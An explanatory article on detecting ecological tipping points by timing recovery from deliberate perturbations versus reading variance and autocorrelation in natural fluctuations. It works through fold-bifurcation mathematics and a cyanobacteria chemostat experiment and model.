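# Measuring recovery after deliberate perturbation, compared with reading natural fluctuations

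## Tipping points and the two ways to detect slowing recovery

A tipping point is the level of an outside condition, such as temperature or nutrient supply, at which a system can no longer stay in its current state and shifts to another. Shallow lakes can turn from clear to murky this way, and dry grassland can turn to bare soil. Such shifts are hard to foresee because the system may look much the same until shortly before it shifts. But it often takes longer to recover from a small disturbance as the tipping point approaches. Researchers can measure this slowing directly, by disturbing the system and timing its return, or infer it from how the system fluctuates when nobody disturbs it.

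### A population that shades itself

Cyanobacteria are photosynthetic microbes that can dominate both lakes and seas. They need light, but strong light damages their photosynthetic machinery. In a dense culture, the cells nearest the lamp absorb much of the light and shade the cells behind them, while in a sparse culture every cell is exposed to the full light. In *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, van der Bolt and van Nes (2021) modelled this effect in a chemostat, a vessel through which fresh medium flows and carries cells away. Their model population grows at a rate of at most 0.49 per day and loses cells at a rate of 0.4 per day, so the cells must photosynthesise at more than four-fifths of their maximum rate, on average, to maintain the population.

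With the lamp at 100 units (micromoles of photons per square metre per second), the model culture settles at about 6.2 grams of cells per cubic metre. Adding cells dims the vessel, so growth falls behind losses and the surplus disappears. If some cells are removed, the rest get more light and grow to make up the gap. A stable state is one to which a system returns in this way. A perturbation is a short disturbance that moves the system away from its stable state without permanently changing the outside conditions, such as pouring off a tenth of the culture. Turning the lamp up and leaving it there is not a perturbation, because it changes the stable state itself.

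The recovery rate, λ, is the fraction of a small displacement that disappears per unit of time, and its inverse, 1/λ, is the recovery time. A culture with a recovery rate of 0.2 per day has a recovery time of five days, after which a little over a third of the original displacement remains.

Suppose someone now raises the light slowly to 800 units. The culture grows denser as the light increases, and its own shade keeps the average cell in tolerable conditions. In a sparse culture under the same lamp, the light damages the cells and growth drops below the losses. As the culture thins, it lets through more light, which does further damage. At 800 units, then, the vessel can remain either densely populated or almost empty. Ecologists use the term alternative stable states for two or more states in which the same system can persist under the same conditions. A threshold density separates the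 two states here, so a culture thinned to just above it recovers, while one thinned to just below it dies away.

If the light is strong enough, no density of cells gives sufficient shade. Solving the model's equations at its default settings puts this tipping point at about 1,050 units. Turning the lamp back to 1,000 would not revive a collapsed culture, because a sparse population can start growing again only once the light drops below about 365. This gap between the conditions for collapse and recovery is called hysteresis. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, warn that it can make a shift effectively irreversible on the timescales that matter to managers, even after the original stress has gone. Faassen, Veraart and colleagues (2015), in *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, found the delayed recovery in living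 cyanobacteria under light stress. However, the cells also adapted to the strong light during the experiment, departed from the path that theory predicted and escaped extinction.

### The ball in the valley

Introductions to the subject usually draw these states as a landscape with a ball on it. The ball's position represents the state of the system, here the density of the culture, and the steepness of the ground under the ball represents how fast that state changes. The dense culture is a ball at the bottom of a valley. A hill on the sparse side separates this valley from a second one, which represents the collapsed state, and the top of the hill marks the threshold density.

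As the light approaches the tipping point, the hilltop sinks and moves closer to the valley floor, so a smaller push will carry the ball over. The valley also flattens, because the ground is level at both the floor and the hilltop, and the slope between them stays gentle when they are close together. A displaced ball then rolls back slowly. This fall of the recovery rate towards zero is called critical slowing down. At the tipping point, the floor and the hilltop merge, the valley disappears and nothing returns the ball. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain that the slowing has been mathematically proven to occur in every continuous model approaching a tipping point of this kind, called a fold bifurcation. In most of the models they reviewed, it begins far from the threshold.

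Resilience is the size of the largest perturbation a system can absorb without shifting to another state. In the drawing, it is the distance from the valley floor to the hilltop. The word also has a rival meaning, "engineering resilience", which is the speed of return after a disturbance, or the recovery rate. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes trace this meaning to the ecologist C. S. Holling. A lake manager wants to know how large a shock the lake could absorb, but finding that limit by experiment means tipping the lake. Measuring how fast the lake recovers from a small push is much safer. Because the valley grows flatter and narrower together, the recovery rate can serve as a gauge of resilience in the first sense.

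Observers have to infer the shape of the valley from the ball's past positions, or from equations they believe describe the system, because they can't see it directly. A slow return shows that the ground near the valley floor is nearly flat, but the position of the hilltop remains an inference. The same is true of fluctuations, which reflect the slope of the valley, according to Arani, Carpenter and colleagues (2021).

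The ball in the drawing has no inertia, so unlike a real ball it does not overshoot the bottom and roll up the other side. Rodríguez-Sánchez, van Nes and Scheffer (2020), in *Climbing Escher's stairs*, compare it to a marble in a very viscous fluid. They also show that no exact landscape exists for most systems with two or more interacting quantities. If predator and prey numbers cycle endlessly, for example, the ball would have to roll downhill all the way round a closed loop, like the walkers on M. C. Escher's impossible staircase.

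A still picture also leaves out how fast conditions change. In van der Bolt and van Nes's model, the culture survived when light rose gradually from 100 to 800 units, which is short of the tipping point. It collapsed when the light rose by slightly more than 50 units a day, because the cells could not multiply fast enough to shade themselves. A single large shock can also push a system out of a deep valley. Both kinds of collapse can happen without recovery slowing first, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe some models in which recovery speeds up before the shift. Scheffer and colleagues point out that recovery also slows, though less markedly, near thresholds where a system changes steeply but does not jump to an alternative state. Slow recovery is therefore a sign of fragility, but a poor basis for predicting when a system will shift.

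### Disturbing the system and timing its return

Active probing means deliberately applying a known perturbation and measuring the response. In the simplest version, researchers remove a small share of the biomass throughout the system, say 5%, and time the return to the earlier level (van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues, 2017, *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator for Loss of Ecosystem Resilience*). Because a single recovery time means little by itself, they have to repeat the test as the stress increases, or run it at several sites under different stress, and see whether recovery takes longer. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) did this with cyanobacteria and found that recovery slowed as the culture approached its critical light level.

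The advantage of active probing is that the experimenter chooses the size and timing of the perturbation and can compare its effects under different conditions. The method requires permission to do some damage, a controlled way to do it, and enough repetitions to average out local differences. This is impossible in some systems. For example, nobody can remove a fixed percentage of the coral from an entire reef.

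It is difficult to choose how large the perturbation should be. In principle it can be tiny, and Scheffer and colleagues argue that such small perturbations carry no risk of pushing the system over the threshold. In the field, however, a tiny perturbation may be lost among natural fluctuations, and one large enough to detect may itself push the system over the threshold. The problem is worst near the tipping point, where the system recovers most slowly and can absorb the least disturbance.

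One way around the problem of scale is to clear a small area completely and watch it recover. Van de Leemput and colleagues simulated this by clearing 1% or 5% of a harvested landscape. The cleared area recovered more slowly as heavier harvesting brought the landscape closer to collapse. In some of their simulations, the bare patch spread instead, and the landscape collapsed at a level of harvesting it would have survived without the clearing.

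### Reading the fluctuations of an undisturbed system

Passive monitoring means recording a system without disturbing it and drawing conclusions from the record. It works because weather, births, deaths and other influences push almost every real system almost constantly. The slower the system recovers, the more of each push's effect remains when the next arrives. These effects add up, so the system wanders further from its average and each reading resembles the one before it more closely. A made-up example with eight daily readings from each of two cultures shows how two statistics measure these changes.

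| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast recovery | 11 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Slow recovery | 11 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

Both cultures average 10, and neither changes by more than 2 from one day to the next. Variance is the average squared difference from the mean. In the fast culture, the differences are 1, 1, −1, 0, −1, −1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so the variance over the eight readings is 0.75. In the slow culture, the differences are 1, 2, 3, 1, −1, −2, −3 and −1. Their squares add up to 30, so the variance is 3.75, five times as large.

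Autocorrelation is the correlation between a quantity now and the same quantity a fixed time earlier, here one day. The estimate is the sum of the seven products of each day's distance from the mean and the next day's, divided by the sum of the squared distances. For the fast culture, the products add up to 0, so the autocorrelation is 0 and yesterday's reading does not help predict today's. For the slow culture, the products add up to 21 and the squares to 30, so the autocorrelation is 0.7. A value close to 1 would mean that each reading is nearly the same as the last.

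Scheffer and colleagues give a less artificial comparison, using a simulated population under random disturbance with light and then heavy harvesting. Far from the tipping point, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 0.016 and the autocorrelation was 0.76. Close to it, they were 0.091 and 0.90. The variance grew more than thirtyfold, while the autocorrelation had much less room to rise because it was already high.

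Passive monitoring doesn't require permission to damage the system and can use existing records, but those records must be long, regular and accurate. Eight readings are far too few, since chance could easily produce either row of the table. *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021) shows that the slower a system responds, the longer the record must be. Parts of the climate respond so slowly, relative to how fast people are now changing it, that modern measurements may not be enough.

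*Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* (Liu, Morr and colleagues, 2026) examines satellite records of vegetation, which often have gaps because cloud hides the ground. A missing day removes one reading from the variance but two of the day-to-day pairs used to calculate the autocorrelation, so the two statistics are based on slightly different data. Outliers lower the autocorrelation and make a system look more resilient than it is. The effect can be large in a short record. If someone had recorded 16 instead of 8 on day six for the slow culture above, its autocorrelation would have been about −0.4 instead of 0.7, and its variance would have risen to 6.75.

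Even a longer record can be ambiguous, because the outside pushes may change. Stormier years raise the variance of a lake's plankton, and more persistent weather can raise the autocorrelation, even if the plankton recover as fast as before. An observer without separate weather data may mistake either change for a loss of resilience. An experimenter who applies the same push each time has a better chance of telling the difference.

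Van de Leemput and colleagues regard timing the recovery from a small experimental disturbance as the most reliable way to identify critical slowing down. Scheffer and colleagues consider systematic tests of that kind impractical or impossible for most natural systems. Both can be right, in which case the choice of method depends on how much reliability a deliberate disturbance adds. Experiments are needed to establish when disturbing a system reveals more about how close it is to a tipping point than a good record of its fluctuations would, and how much labour, damage and risk of triggering the collapse this involves.

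## What theory says each method can measure

Under ideal conditions, timing a recovery and recording natural fluctuations can both be used to estimate the recovery rate λ. The two methods need different amounts of data and can be affected by different sources of error.

### Recovery from one perturbation

Let x be the displacement from the resting state, for example the amount by which the density of a culture exceeds or falls short of its usual level. In the simplest rule for recovery, the speed of return is proportional to the displacement:

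dx/dt = −λx

With λ = 0.2 per day, a culture that is 1 gram short regains cells at 0.2 grams a day, and one that is half a gram short regains them at 0.1 grams a day. The return gets slower as it proceeds, along the curve

x(t) = x₀e^(−λt)

where x₀ is the displacement just after the perturbation. About 37% of it remains after one recovery time, 14% after two and 5% after three. On a logarithmic scale this curve is a straight line with slope −λ. An experimenter can therefore fit a line to the readings and doesn't have to decide when the system is fully back, which under this rule it never quite is.

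Few real systems obey such a simple rule exactly, but almost any smooth system obeys it approximately when the displacement is small. If we plot the state's rate of change against the state itself, the curve crosses zero at the resting state. Close to that point the curve is nearly a straight line with slope −λ. The error in this straight-line approximation grows with the square of the displacement, so halving the perturbation cuts the error to a quarter.

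Pirani and Jafarpour (2022) start from this approximation in *Network Critical Slowing Down* and build two tests for an approaching threshold in networks of oscillators and in swarms. One test follows the recovery from a perturbation of known size, the other uses the spread that random noise produces, and both depend on the same slope.

### A system under constant small pushes

To describe an undisturbed system, we add noise to the recovery rule:

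dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here dW stands for independent random pushes that average zero, and σ is their strength. If nothing pulled the system back, the standard deviation of its displacement would be σ after one unit of time and 2σ after four. Mathematicians call the full model, with the pull included, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process.

The variance settles where the noise and the recovery balance. In a short time dt, the noise adds σ² dt to the variance. Recovery shrinks every displacement by a fraction λ dt, and so shrinks the squared displacements by a fraction of about 2λ dt. The two effects cancel when

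variance = σ²/(2λ)

The autocorrelation follows from the recovery curve. Take any reading x and look again a time Δt later. The pushes in between are as likely to be upward as downward, so on average the new reading is x multiplied by e^(−λΔt), just as if the system had recovered without noise. That factor is the autocorrelation:

autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

*Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) uses these two formulas to explain why fluctuations grow larger and last longer as λ falls towards zero.

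Rearranging the second formula gives λ from the autocorrelation alone. The slowly recovering culture in the made-up table earlier had a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.7, which would give a recovery rate of 0.36 per day and a recovery time of 2.8 days if eight readings were enough for a reliable estimate. The variance alone doesn't determine λ, because it also depends on σ. If the variance doubles, λ could have halved or σ² could have doubled.

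A long record of natural fluctuations consists of many small, overlapping recoveries, and it contains the same λ that an experimenter would measure by perturbing the system. This holds if the system stays close to its resting state, responds in proportion to its displacement, and receives noise of constant strength, with each push independent of the others.

In practice, outside conditions drift during the record, so analysts first remove the slow trend and then calculate the statistics in a window that slides along the series. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, used windows half as long as the series. They also point out that many sampling schemes deliberately space readings far apart to avoid autocorrelation, which this method depends on.

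### The simplest tipping point

One equation contains the essentials of a fold bifurcation, the kind of tipping point at which a valley floor and a hilltop merge:

dx/dt = r − x²

Here x is the state itself, not its displacement from rest, and r is the outside condition. The tipping point is at r = 0, and a larger r is safer. When r is positive, the state stops changing at √r and −√r. The speed is negative slightly above √r and positive slightly below it, so the system returns from either side and √r is the stable state. Around −√r the signs are reversed and the system moves away from it, so −√r is the threshold.

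The distance between the stable and unstable states is 2√r. The slope of r − x² at the stable state is −2√r, so the recovery rate λ is also 2√r. In this equation, the recovery rate therefore equals the size of the push that would tip the system. In other units the two would be proportional, with a constant that nobody knows for a real lake. But if the recovery rate has halved since the last measurement, the distance to the threshold has roughly halved too, provided the system is close enough to a fold for this equation to describe it.

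The table compares a system far from the tipping point with one close to it, both under noise of strength σ = 0.02.

| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 1 | 0.2 |
| Recovery time | 1 | 5 |
| Distance to the unstable state | 1 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Standard deviation | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| Autocorrelation one time unit apart | 0.37 | 0.82 |

The recovery time and the variance both grow fivefold, but only after r has fallen by 96%. Most of the slowing comes late. When r drops from 0.25 to 0.16, more than a third of the way to the tipping point, the recovery rate falls only from 1 to 0.8.

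The slowing is spread more evenly over the approach to some other thresholds. At a transcritical bifurcation, where two resting states cross and exchange stability, λ falls in direct proportion to the remaining distance in the outside condition. Halving that distance halves the recovery rate and doubles the variance. At a fold, the same change reduces the recovery rate by 29% and raises the variance by 41%. In many ecological models, a species goes extinct at a transcritical bifurcation.

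In *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, Van Nes and Scheffer (2007) tested whether recovery slows early enough to be useful. They used six ecological models, three with a fold and three with a transcritical bifurcation, including models of grazed vegetation, plants in shallow lakes and competing species. In all six, the slowing was apparent well before the threshold. They concluded that the recovery rate is a good indicator of resilience.

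They explain the slowing by continuity. Because λ is positive on the safe side and zero at the threshold, it must pass through the values in between if the system changes smoothly with the outside condition. The argument doesn't establish how early the decline becomes noticeable, which is why the six models are useful evidence.

### What one perturbation is worth

The pull back toward a system's resting state can be measured only when the system is displaced, and a larger displacement makes the pull easier to distinguish from noise. The precision of an estimate of λ therefore depends on the squared displacement, summed over the observation time. An experimenter can make this total large by pushing the system hard, while someone who only observes has to wait for natural fluctuations to build it up.

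Larédo and Tran (2020), in *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community*, give the error of the best estimate in both situations, assuming continuous and exact readings and a known resting state. For an undisturbed record of length T,

error variance = 2λ/T

and for one complete recovery from a displacement x₀,

error variance = 2λσ²/x₀²

The first formula is accurate for long records and the second for perturbations that are large compared with the noise. They are easier to compare if we measure time in recovery times and displacement in standard deviations of the natural fluctuations. An undisturbed record lasting n recovery times then gives λ with a typical relative error of √(2/n), while a perturbation of m standard deviations gives it with a relative error of 2/m. The two errors are equal when n = m²/2.

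A perturbation of ten standard deviations therefore gives λ to within about 20%, the same precision as an undisturbed record lasting 50 recovery times. After the perturbation, 86% of the information comes within the first recovery time and 98% within two. For a culture with a recovery time of five days, this means observing for about ten days after one perturbation or for 250 days without one. If a forest's recovery time were 50 years, the undisturbed record would have to cover 2,500 years.

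The advantage of perturbing the system disappears when the perturbation is small. A perturbation of two standard deviations provides only as much information as observing natural fluctuations for two recovery times.

The experimenter also has to know the resting level, which takes some undisturbed observation. Averaging over eight recovery times estimates it to within about half a standard deviation, a small error compared with a displacement of ten standard deviations. Infrequent readings reduce the precision of passive monitoring more than that of a recovery test. With one reading per recovery time, Larédo and Tran's formulas imply that an undisturbed record must be about three times as long to be as precise as one with continuous readings. The error variance of a recovery test rises by only about 40%.

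An error of 20% is small enough to distinguish the two systems in the table, whose recovery rates differ fivefold. Early warning requires more precision. To detect the fall in recovery rate from 1 to 0.8 with reasonable confidence, an observer would have to know both rates to within about 5%. That requires observing the undisturbed system for 800 recovery times at each level of stress, or sixteen perturbations of ten standard deviations.

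### How hard can the experimenter push?

The calculation so far ignores the threshold. At r = 0.25, the unstable state is 1 unit away and the natural fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.014, so the system can absorb a push of up to about 71 standard deviations. At r = 0.01, the distance is only 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.032, so the system can absorb only about 6. A perturbation of ten standard deviations, which worked well at r = 0.25, would therefore push the system past the threshold at r = 0.01.

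Even these limits are too loose, because the linear rule fails well before the threshold. In the fold equation, a system pushed towards the threshold starts to return at a rate of λ times one minus the fraction of the distance to the threshold that the push covered, so a push that covers half the distance gives half the initial rate expected from the linear rule. In the safe system, a push of ten standard deviations covers 14% of the distance, and fitting the linear rule to the whole recovery underestimates λ by about 10%, which is less than the random error. In the endangered system, a push that covered 14% of the distance would be smaller than one standard deviation, and the experimenter would learn almost nothing from it.

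The experimenter could still push the system halfway to the threshold there, a distance of about 3 standard deviations. But that push would give only as much information as about five recovery times of undisturbed record, and the experimenter would have to correct for the curvature. Active probing therefore has its largest statistical advantage far from the tipping point, where the recovery rate changes least, and loses most of that advantage close to it.

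Repeating the perturbation can recover some of the precision, since averaging four results halves the random error of one. It doesn't remove the error from curvature, which is the same each time. Where practical, pushing the system away from the threshold helps with both problems. An example is adding cells to a culture instead of removing them. In the fold equation, such a push can't tip the system, which returns slightly faster than the linear rule predicts. Averaging the results of equal pushes in opposite directions cancels most of the error from curvature.

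### What misleads an observer of fluctuations

Changing noise is the most obvious problem for the variance. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, shows that gradually strengthening noise can produce an almost perfect upward trend in the variance with no tipping point ahead. Masuda therefore examines the shape of the rise. Near a fold, the variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the fold, so it should rise ever more steeply. The method raises an alarm only when an accelerating curve of this general kind fits the data much better than a straight line, and it then estimates where the curve would become infinite.

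In 100 simulations of a system approaching a fold, the method always gave a warning before the tipping point, but it was less reliable at estimating where the tipping point was. The true value was 3.08 on the scale of the external condition, and the earliest warnings, those before 2.4, came with estimates well below that. The simulations provided 100 readings at each of up to 50 levels of stress, far more than most field records contain. If the noise itself grew along an accelerating curve, its variance would look the same as that of a system about to tip.

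Constant noise can also mislead if its pushes are not independent. Suppose a system with a recovery time of one day is driven by weather that also persists for about a day. A run of warm days keeps pushing the system the same way, so its displacement lasts longer. The autocorrelation from one day to the next is then 0.74 instead of 0.37, and the standard formula would give a recovery time of 3.3 days.

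Pushes that tend to reverse themselves have the opposite effect. In *On Ornstein-Uhlenbeck driven by Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, Bercu, Proia and Savy (2012) analysed such noise, which drifts back to its own average at a rate ρ, and proved that the standard estimate converges to λ + ρ instead of λ. A longer record makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error.

This matters less if the aim is only to tell whether λ is falling. If the noise stays correlated in the same way throughout the record, the estimate is wrong at every point but can still move in the right direction. That may explain why Dutta, Sharma and Abbott (2017), in *Robustness of early warning signals for catastrophic and non-catastrophic transitions*, found in simulations that variance and autocorrelation generally gave good warning of a fold, whatever the strength or persistence of the noise, and that the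 length of the record made much more difference.

Measurement error makes recovery look faster than it is. Errors on different days are unrelated, so they add to the variance but not to the covariance between days. Error with the same variance as the real fluctuations halves the autocorrelation. For the endangered system in the table, the autocorrelation would drop from 0.82 to 0.41, and the apparent recovery time from 5 to 1.1. An instrument that becomes more accurate over the years would therefore produce a rising autocorrelation, and so a false warning, in a system that hasn't changed.

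Li, Kenney and Gu (2026), in *State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error*, found the effect in real data on human microbes. Their model, which separates the fluctuations from the measurement error, gave recovery rates mostly between 0.12 and 0.36 per day, much lower than earlier estimates that had ignored the error. In their simulations, estimates were best when the system lost between about a tenth and two-thirds of its displacement from one reading to the next, and when the error variance was smaller than the variance of the real fluctuations. When recovery is much slower, λ is hard to distinguish from zero, and when it is much faster, each reading is nearly independent of the last and contains little information about the recovery.

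### When conditions change too fast

The formulas assume that the system stays close to its resting state while outside conditions change. Clarke and colleagues tested how slow the change has to be. They simulated a system with a fold and varied the ratio of its response time to the time over which conditions changed. For each ratio, they generated 5,000 series that approached the tipping point and compared them with series in which conditions stayed constant.

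Trends in variance and autocorrelation distinguished the two groups only when the system responded at least ten times as fast as the conditions changed, or more than a hundred times as fast if the window was badly chosen. The precision formula helps explain this limit. When the system was ten times as fast, the simulated record lasted about twelve recovery times at the initial rate, which is enough to estimate a constant λ to within about 40%. But λ fell by a factor of about 3.5 over that record, and the observer had to detect the fall by comparing windows that each contained only part of the data.

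Parts of the climate fail this test by a wide margin. Clarke and colleagues took 50 years as the timescale of current climate change and roughly estimated the ratio of response time to that timescale for six large systems. The ratio was 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. Only convection in the ocean's southern polar gyre, the fastest system on their list, came near the limit of one-tenth.

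They suggest using differences between places instead of changes over time. If a forest consists of many patches that fluctuate almost independently, the variance among the patches on a single day contains the same information as a long record from one patch. In their simulations, this spatial signal still had some predictive skill when the system responded only as fast as the conditions changed. It also produced fewer false alarms when the system was moving away from the tipping point. But it failed when the patches were so closely connected that the whole area fluctuated together, as an ocean current may. When conditions changed much faster than the system could respond, neither the spatial nor the temporal signal worked.

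A recovery test needs steady conditions for only two or three recovery times, so it can tolerate faster change than a record of fluctuations from one place. But if the resting state moves during the recovery, the experimenter will mistake part of that movement for a faster or slower return. This risk increases near the tipping point, where each recovery takes longer.

### Pushing in the wrong direction

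Most systems have several changing quantities, which can recover at different rates. As a tipping point approaches, usually only one combination of them slows down, while the others recover as fast as before. Natural noise tends to push a system in many directions, and the slow combination accumulates the largest fluctuations. An experimenter who pushes the system in only one direction may largely miss the slow combination.

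Suppose that one combination recovers at a rate of 2 per day and another, the one about to fail, at 0.1. If nine-tenths of the perturbation falls on the fast combination, the total displacement follows

x(t) = 0.9e^(−2t) + 0.1e^(−0.1t)

After one day, 79% of the displacement is gone, and the system appears to have a recovery time of well under a day. The slow part becomes visible only after the fast part has died away, and by then the displacement is so small that noise may hide it. An experimenter can reduce this problem by disturbing the quantity thought to be closest to failure, or by disturbing several quantities in turn and looking for the slowest return.

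A passive observer can also record the wrong quantity, one that contributes little to the slow combination. The location of a push matters too. In a large landscape, a cleared patch may refill from its surroundings, and how long this takes depends partly on the patch's size.

### Transitions that give no slowing

Both methods estimate λ, so neither can warn of a transition that leaves λ unchanged. Dutta and colleagues describe two kinds. In the first, a large shock or an unlucky run of small ones causes a collapse while conditions stay the same. In the second, conditions pass a critical value and the system collapses, but its recovery rate doesn't fall towards zero beforehand. Their example is a model of a consumer whose young and adults feed on different resources.

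Van Nes and Scheffer give the mathematical distinction behind this second group, which is between local and global bifurcations. At a local bifurcation, such as a fold, the resting state loses stability, and recovery near it must slow down. A global bifurcation changes the system's behaviour further from the resting state. For example, a population cycle may grow until it touches the threshold and breaks up. Small pushes near a resting state do not reveal such a change.

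Collapse from fast change, as when the light rose too quickly for the model algae to shade themselves, falls between these cases. In a simulated example, *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) found that autocorrelation rose late and that variance rose noticeably only after the usual tipping time. Both statistics did rise before the moment when noise was most likely to tip the system, which is another way to define the tipping time.

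Noise can also tip a system before it reaches an ordinary fold, while its recovery is still slowing. At r = 0.003 in the example above, the threshold would be only about 2.6 standard deviations away, and natural fluctuations would soon carry the system across it. The recovery rate would still be about 0.11 then, so anyone waiting for it to approach zero would wait too long.

The reverse error, slowing without a collapse, is possible at the steep but continuous changes mentioned earlier. Recovery also slows when a steady population is about to begin small, regular cycles. Kéfi and colleagues (2013) concluded that researchers still lack indicators specific to catastrophic shifts. Dutta and colleagues conclude that, before interpreting the warning signs, researchers need to know what kind of transition a system could undergo.

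## The cyanobacteria experiment

Cyanobacteria in a laboratory vessel are a convenient test of these ideas because biologists know in advance to expect a fold transition at the light level where the cells can no longer shade one another enough. Veraart and colleagues raised the light on a culture until it collapsed, and timed its recovery from small disturbances along the way. They wrote in their 2012 paper that evidence of critical slowing down in living systems was still lacking.

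### Why the cells need shade

Light damages cyanobacteria when their pigments absorb more energy than the cells can use. The cells can protect themselves, but van der Bolt and van Nes point out that doing so also slows photosynthesis. Biologists call the decline of photosynthesis in strong light photoinhibition.

In open water, the cells have other ways to avoid the light. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of living and artificial networks, describes some cyanobacteria that move away from strong light and others that clump together under harmful blue light and loosen the clumps under green. In a small, brightly lit vessel, the cells can't move anywhere darker, so their main protection is the shade of other cells.

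### Diluting the culture while the light rises

*Probabilistic early warning signals* (Laitinen, Dakos and Lahti, 2021) describes the procedure in a reanalysis of the data. The experimenters gradually raised the light to harmful levels over 29 days, until the population collapsed. Every four or five days, they diluted the culture to remove about 10% of its biomass, then let it grow back.

Dilution is a good perturbation for this purpose because the experimenter knows its size and can repeat it without adjusting the lamp. It also thins the whole population at once, so there is no undisturbed area from which cells could refill a gap.

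The experimenters tracked the regrowth by continuously measuring the light leaving the vessel. These readings show how much the culture dims the light, from which the density of cells can be inferred. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting series of 7,784 readings at five-minute intervals. *Recovery rates reflect distance to tipping point* (Veraart, 2022) provides the chemostat data as an open dataset.

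The culture recovered more slowly as the light approached the critical level. Veraart and colleagues found this slowing over a large range of conditions, not just in the last days before the collapse. Autocorrelation in the small natural fluctuations also rose towards the tipping point. The experiment therefore supports both active probing and passive monitoring. The dilutions provide the more direct evidence, and Veraart and colleagues call autocorrelation an indirect indicator of slowing.

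They write that random fluctuations rule out predicting when a transition will come, but that either sign of slowing may serve to rank systems "on a broad scale from resilient to fragile". Someone comparing two similar cultures could tell which was more likely to collapse after a shock, but not when either would collapse.

The mathematics of a fold may explain why a forecast is so much harder. Near the tipping point, the further increase in light needed to reach it is proportional to the square of the recovery rate, so a 20% error in the rate produces an error of about 40% in the estimated increase. To predict the date of tipping, a forecaster would also have to know how fast the light will rise and whether a chance fluctuation will tip the culture early.

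### How strong is the evidence from the fluctuations?

Laitinen and colleagues tested the rise in autocorrelation again with three statistical models, using every fifteenth reading, which left 454 readings before the collapse. They decided beforehand to count a rising trend as a warning if its p-value was below 0.1, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. The standard sliding-window method gave 0.118, just above the limit. A model whose autocorrelation can change continuously gave 0.014. A Bayesian version of that model, which estimates the probability of a rising trend directly, gave about 0.07.

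The lowest of these values is the least trustworthy, because the method that produced it gave many more false alarms than the other two in their simulations. For both non-Bayesian methods, their table lists exactly the same trend strengths for the cyanobacteria as for an unrelated climate record, which looks like a copying error. The results favour a rise in autocorrelation, but this one series does not firmly establish it.

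The series includes the dilutions and the regrowth after each one, so an autocorrelation calculated from all of it partly reflects the experimenters' perturbations rather than natural fluctuations. Nathaniel and colleagues reduced this problem by using only the last 250 readings before each new dilution, which span a little under a day. In each of these six stretches, they measured the error in predicting the next reading from a small set of steadily decaying patterns. This error should grow near a fold, and it did. But a rising trend in one culture doesn't show how often the error would rise in a culture that was not about to collapse.

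According to *Network resilience*, however, the variance in population density did not increase before the cyanobacteria collapsed. The random disturbances may have weakened enough to offset the effect of slower recovery, or the intervals between dilutions may have been too short for slow fluctuations to develop fully. The review also mentions that the quantum yield of photosystem II, roughly the share of absorbed light that the cells use, fell significantly as the tipping point approached. This warning sign is specific to photosynthetic organisms.

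### Calculating the recovery rate from a model

The three-component model by van der Bolt and van Nes can be used to calculate how fast such a culture should recover at any light level. They based its settings partly on the later hysteresis experiment by Faassen, Veraart and colleagues.

The first is the fading of light. The lamp shines through one wall of a vessel 5 centimetres deep, and the light declines exponentially on its way to the far wall:

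I(z) = I₀e^(−kAz)

Here I₀ is the light at the near wall, z is the distance from that wall in metres, A is the density of cells in grams per cubic metre, and k = 3 is how strongly the cells absorb light. The full model also includes absorption by the water and other substances, but this is negligible at its default value. At a density of 6.2, about 40% of the light reaches the far wall.

Next comes production, the rate at which cells grow at a given light level:

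P(I) = 0.49 × I/(aI² + bI + c)

With the constants a, b and c, this curve peaks at a light level of 150 units, where the cells grow at 0.49 per day. Growth slows to 0.40 per day at 62 or 365 units, and to 0.21 per day at 1,000 units.

The last component is loss. The flow through the vessel and the cells' own respiration remove a fraction l = 0.4 of the population per day. If P̄ is the production rate averaged over the depth of the vessel, the density changes at the rate

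dA/dt = (P̄ − l)A

and the culture is at rest when average production equals loss.

To find the recovery rate, imagine adding a few cells to a culture at rest. The light that reaches a cell depends on how many cells stand between it and the lamp. Adding cells throughout the vessel therefore has the same effect on total production as leaving all the existing cells in their old light and placing the new ones behind them, at the dark end. There the extra cells grow at the rate P(I_D), where I_D is the light at the far wall, and disappear at the rate l. The surplus therefore shrinks at the rate

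λ = l − P(I_D)

The formal derivation gives the same answer. Let D be the depth of the vessel and let u = Az be the amount of biomass the light has passed through. Average production is then

P̄ = (1/AD) ∫ P(I₀e^(−ku)) du, with u running from 0 to AD

Differentiating P̄ with respect to A and multiplying by A gives P(I_D) − P̄. At rest P̄ equals l, so the slope of dA/dt is P(I_D) − l. The recovery rate is the negative of this slope, l − P(I_D).

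All the figures in the table come from applying the model's formula at the default settings, not from measurements of a living culture. The last column shows the culture's resilience, which is how much of it an experimenter would have to remove at once to make it collapse.

| Light at the lamp side | Density at rest | Light at the far wall | Recovery rate per day | Recovery time in days | Loss that causes collapse |
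|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 40 | 0.08 | 12 | Recovers from any partial loss |
| 400 | 19.5 | 22 | 0.19 | 5 | 94% |
| 800 | 21.8 | 31 | 0.13 | 8 | 47% |
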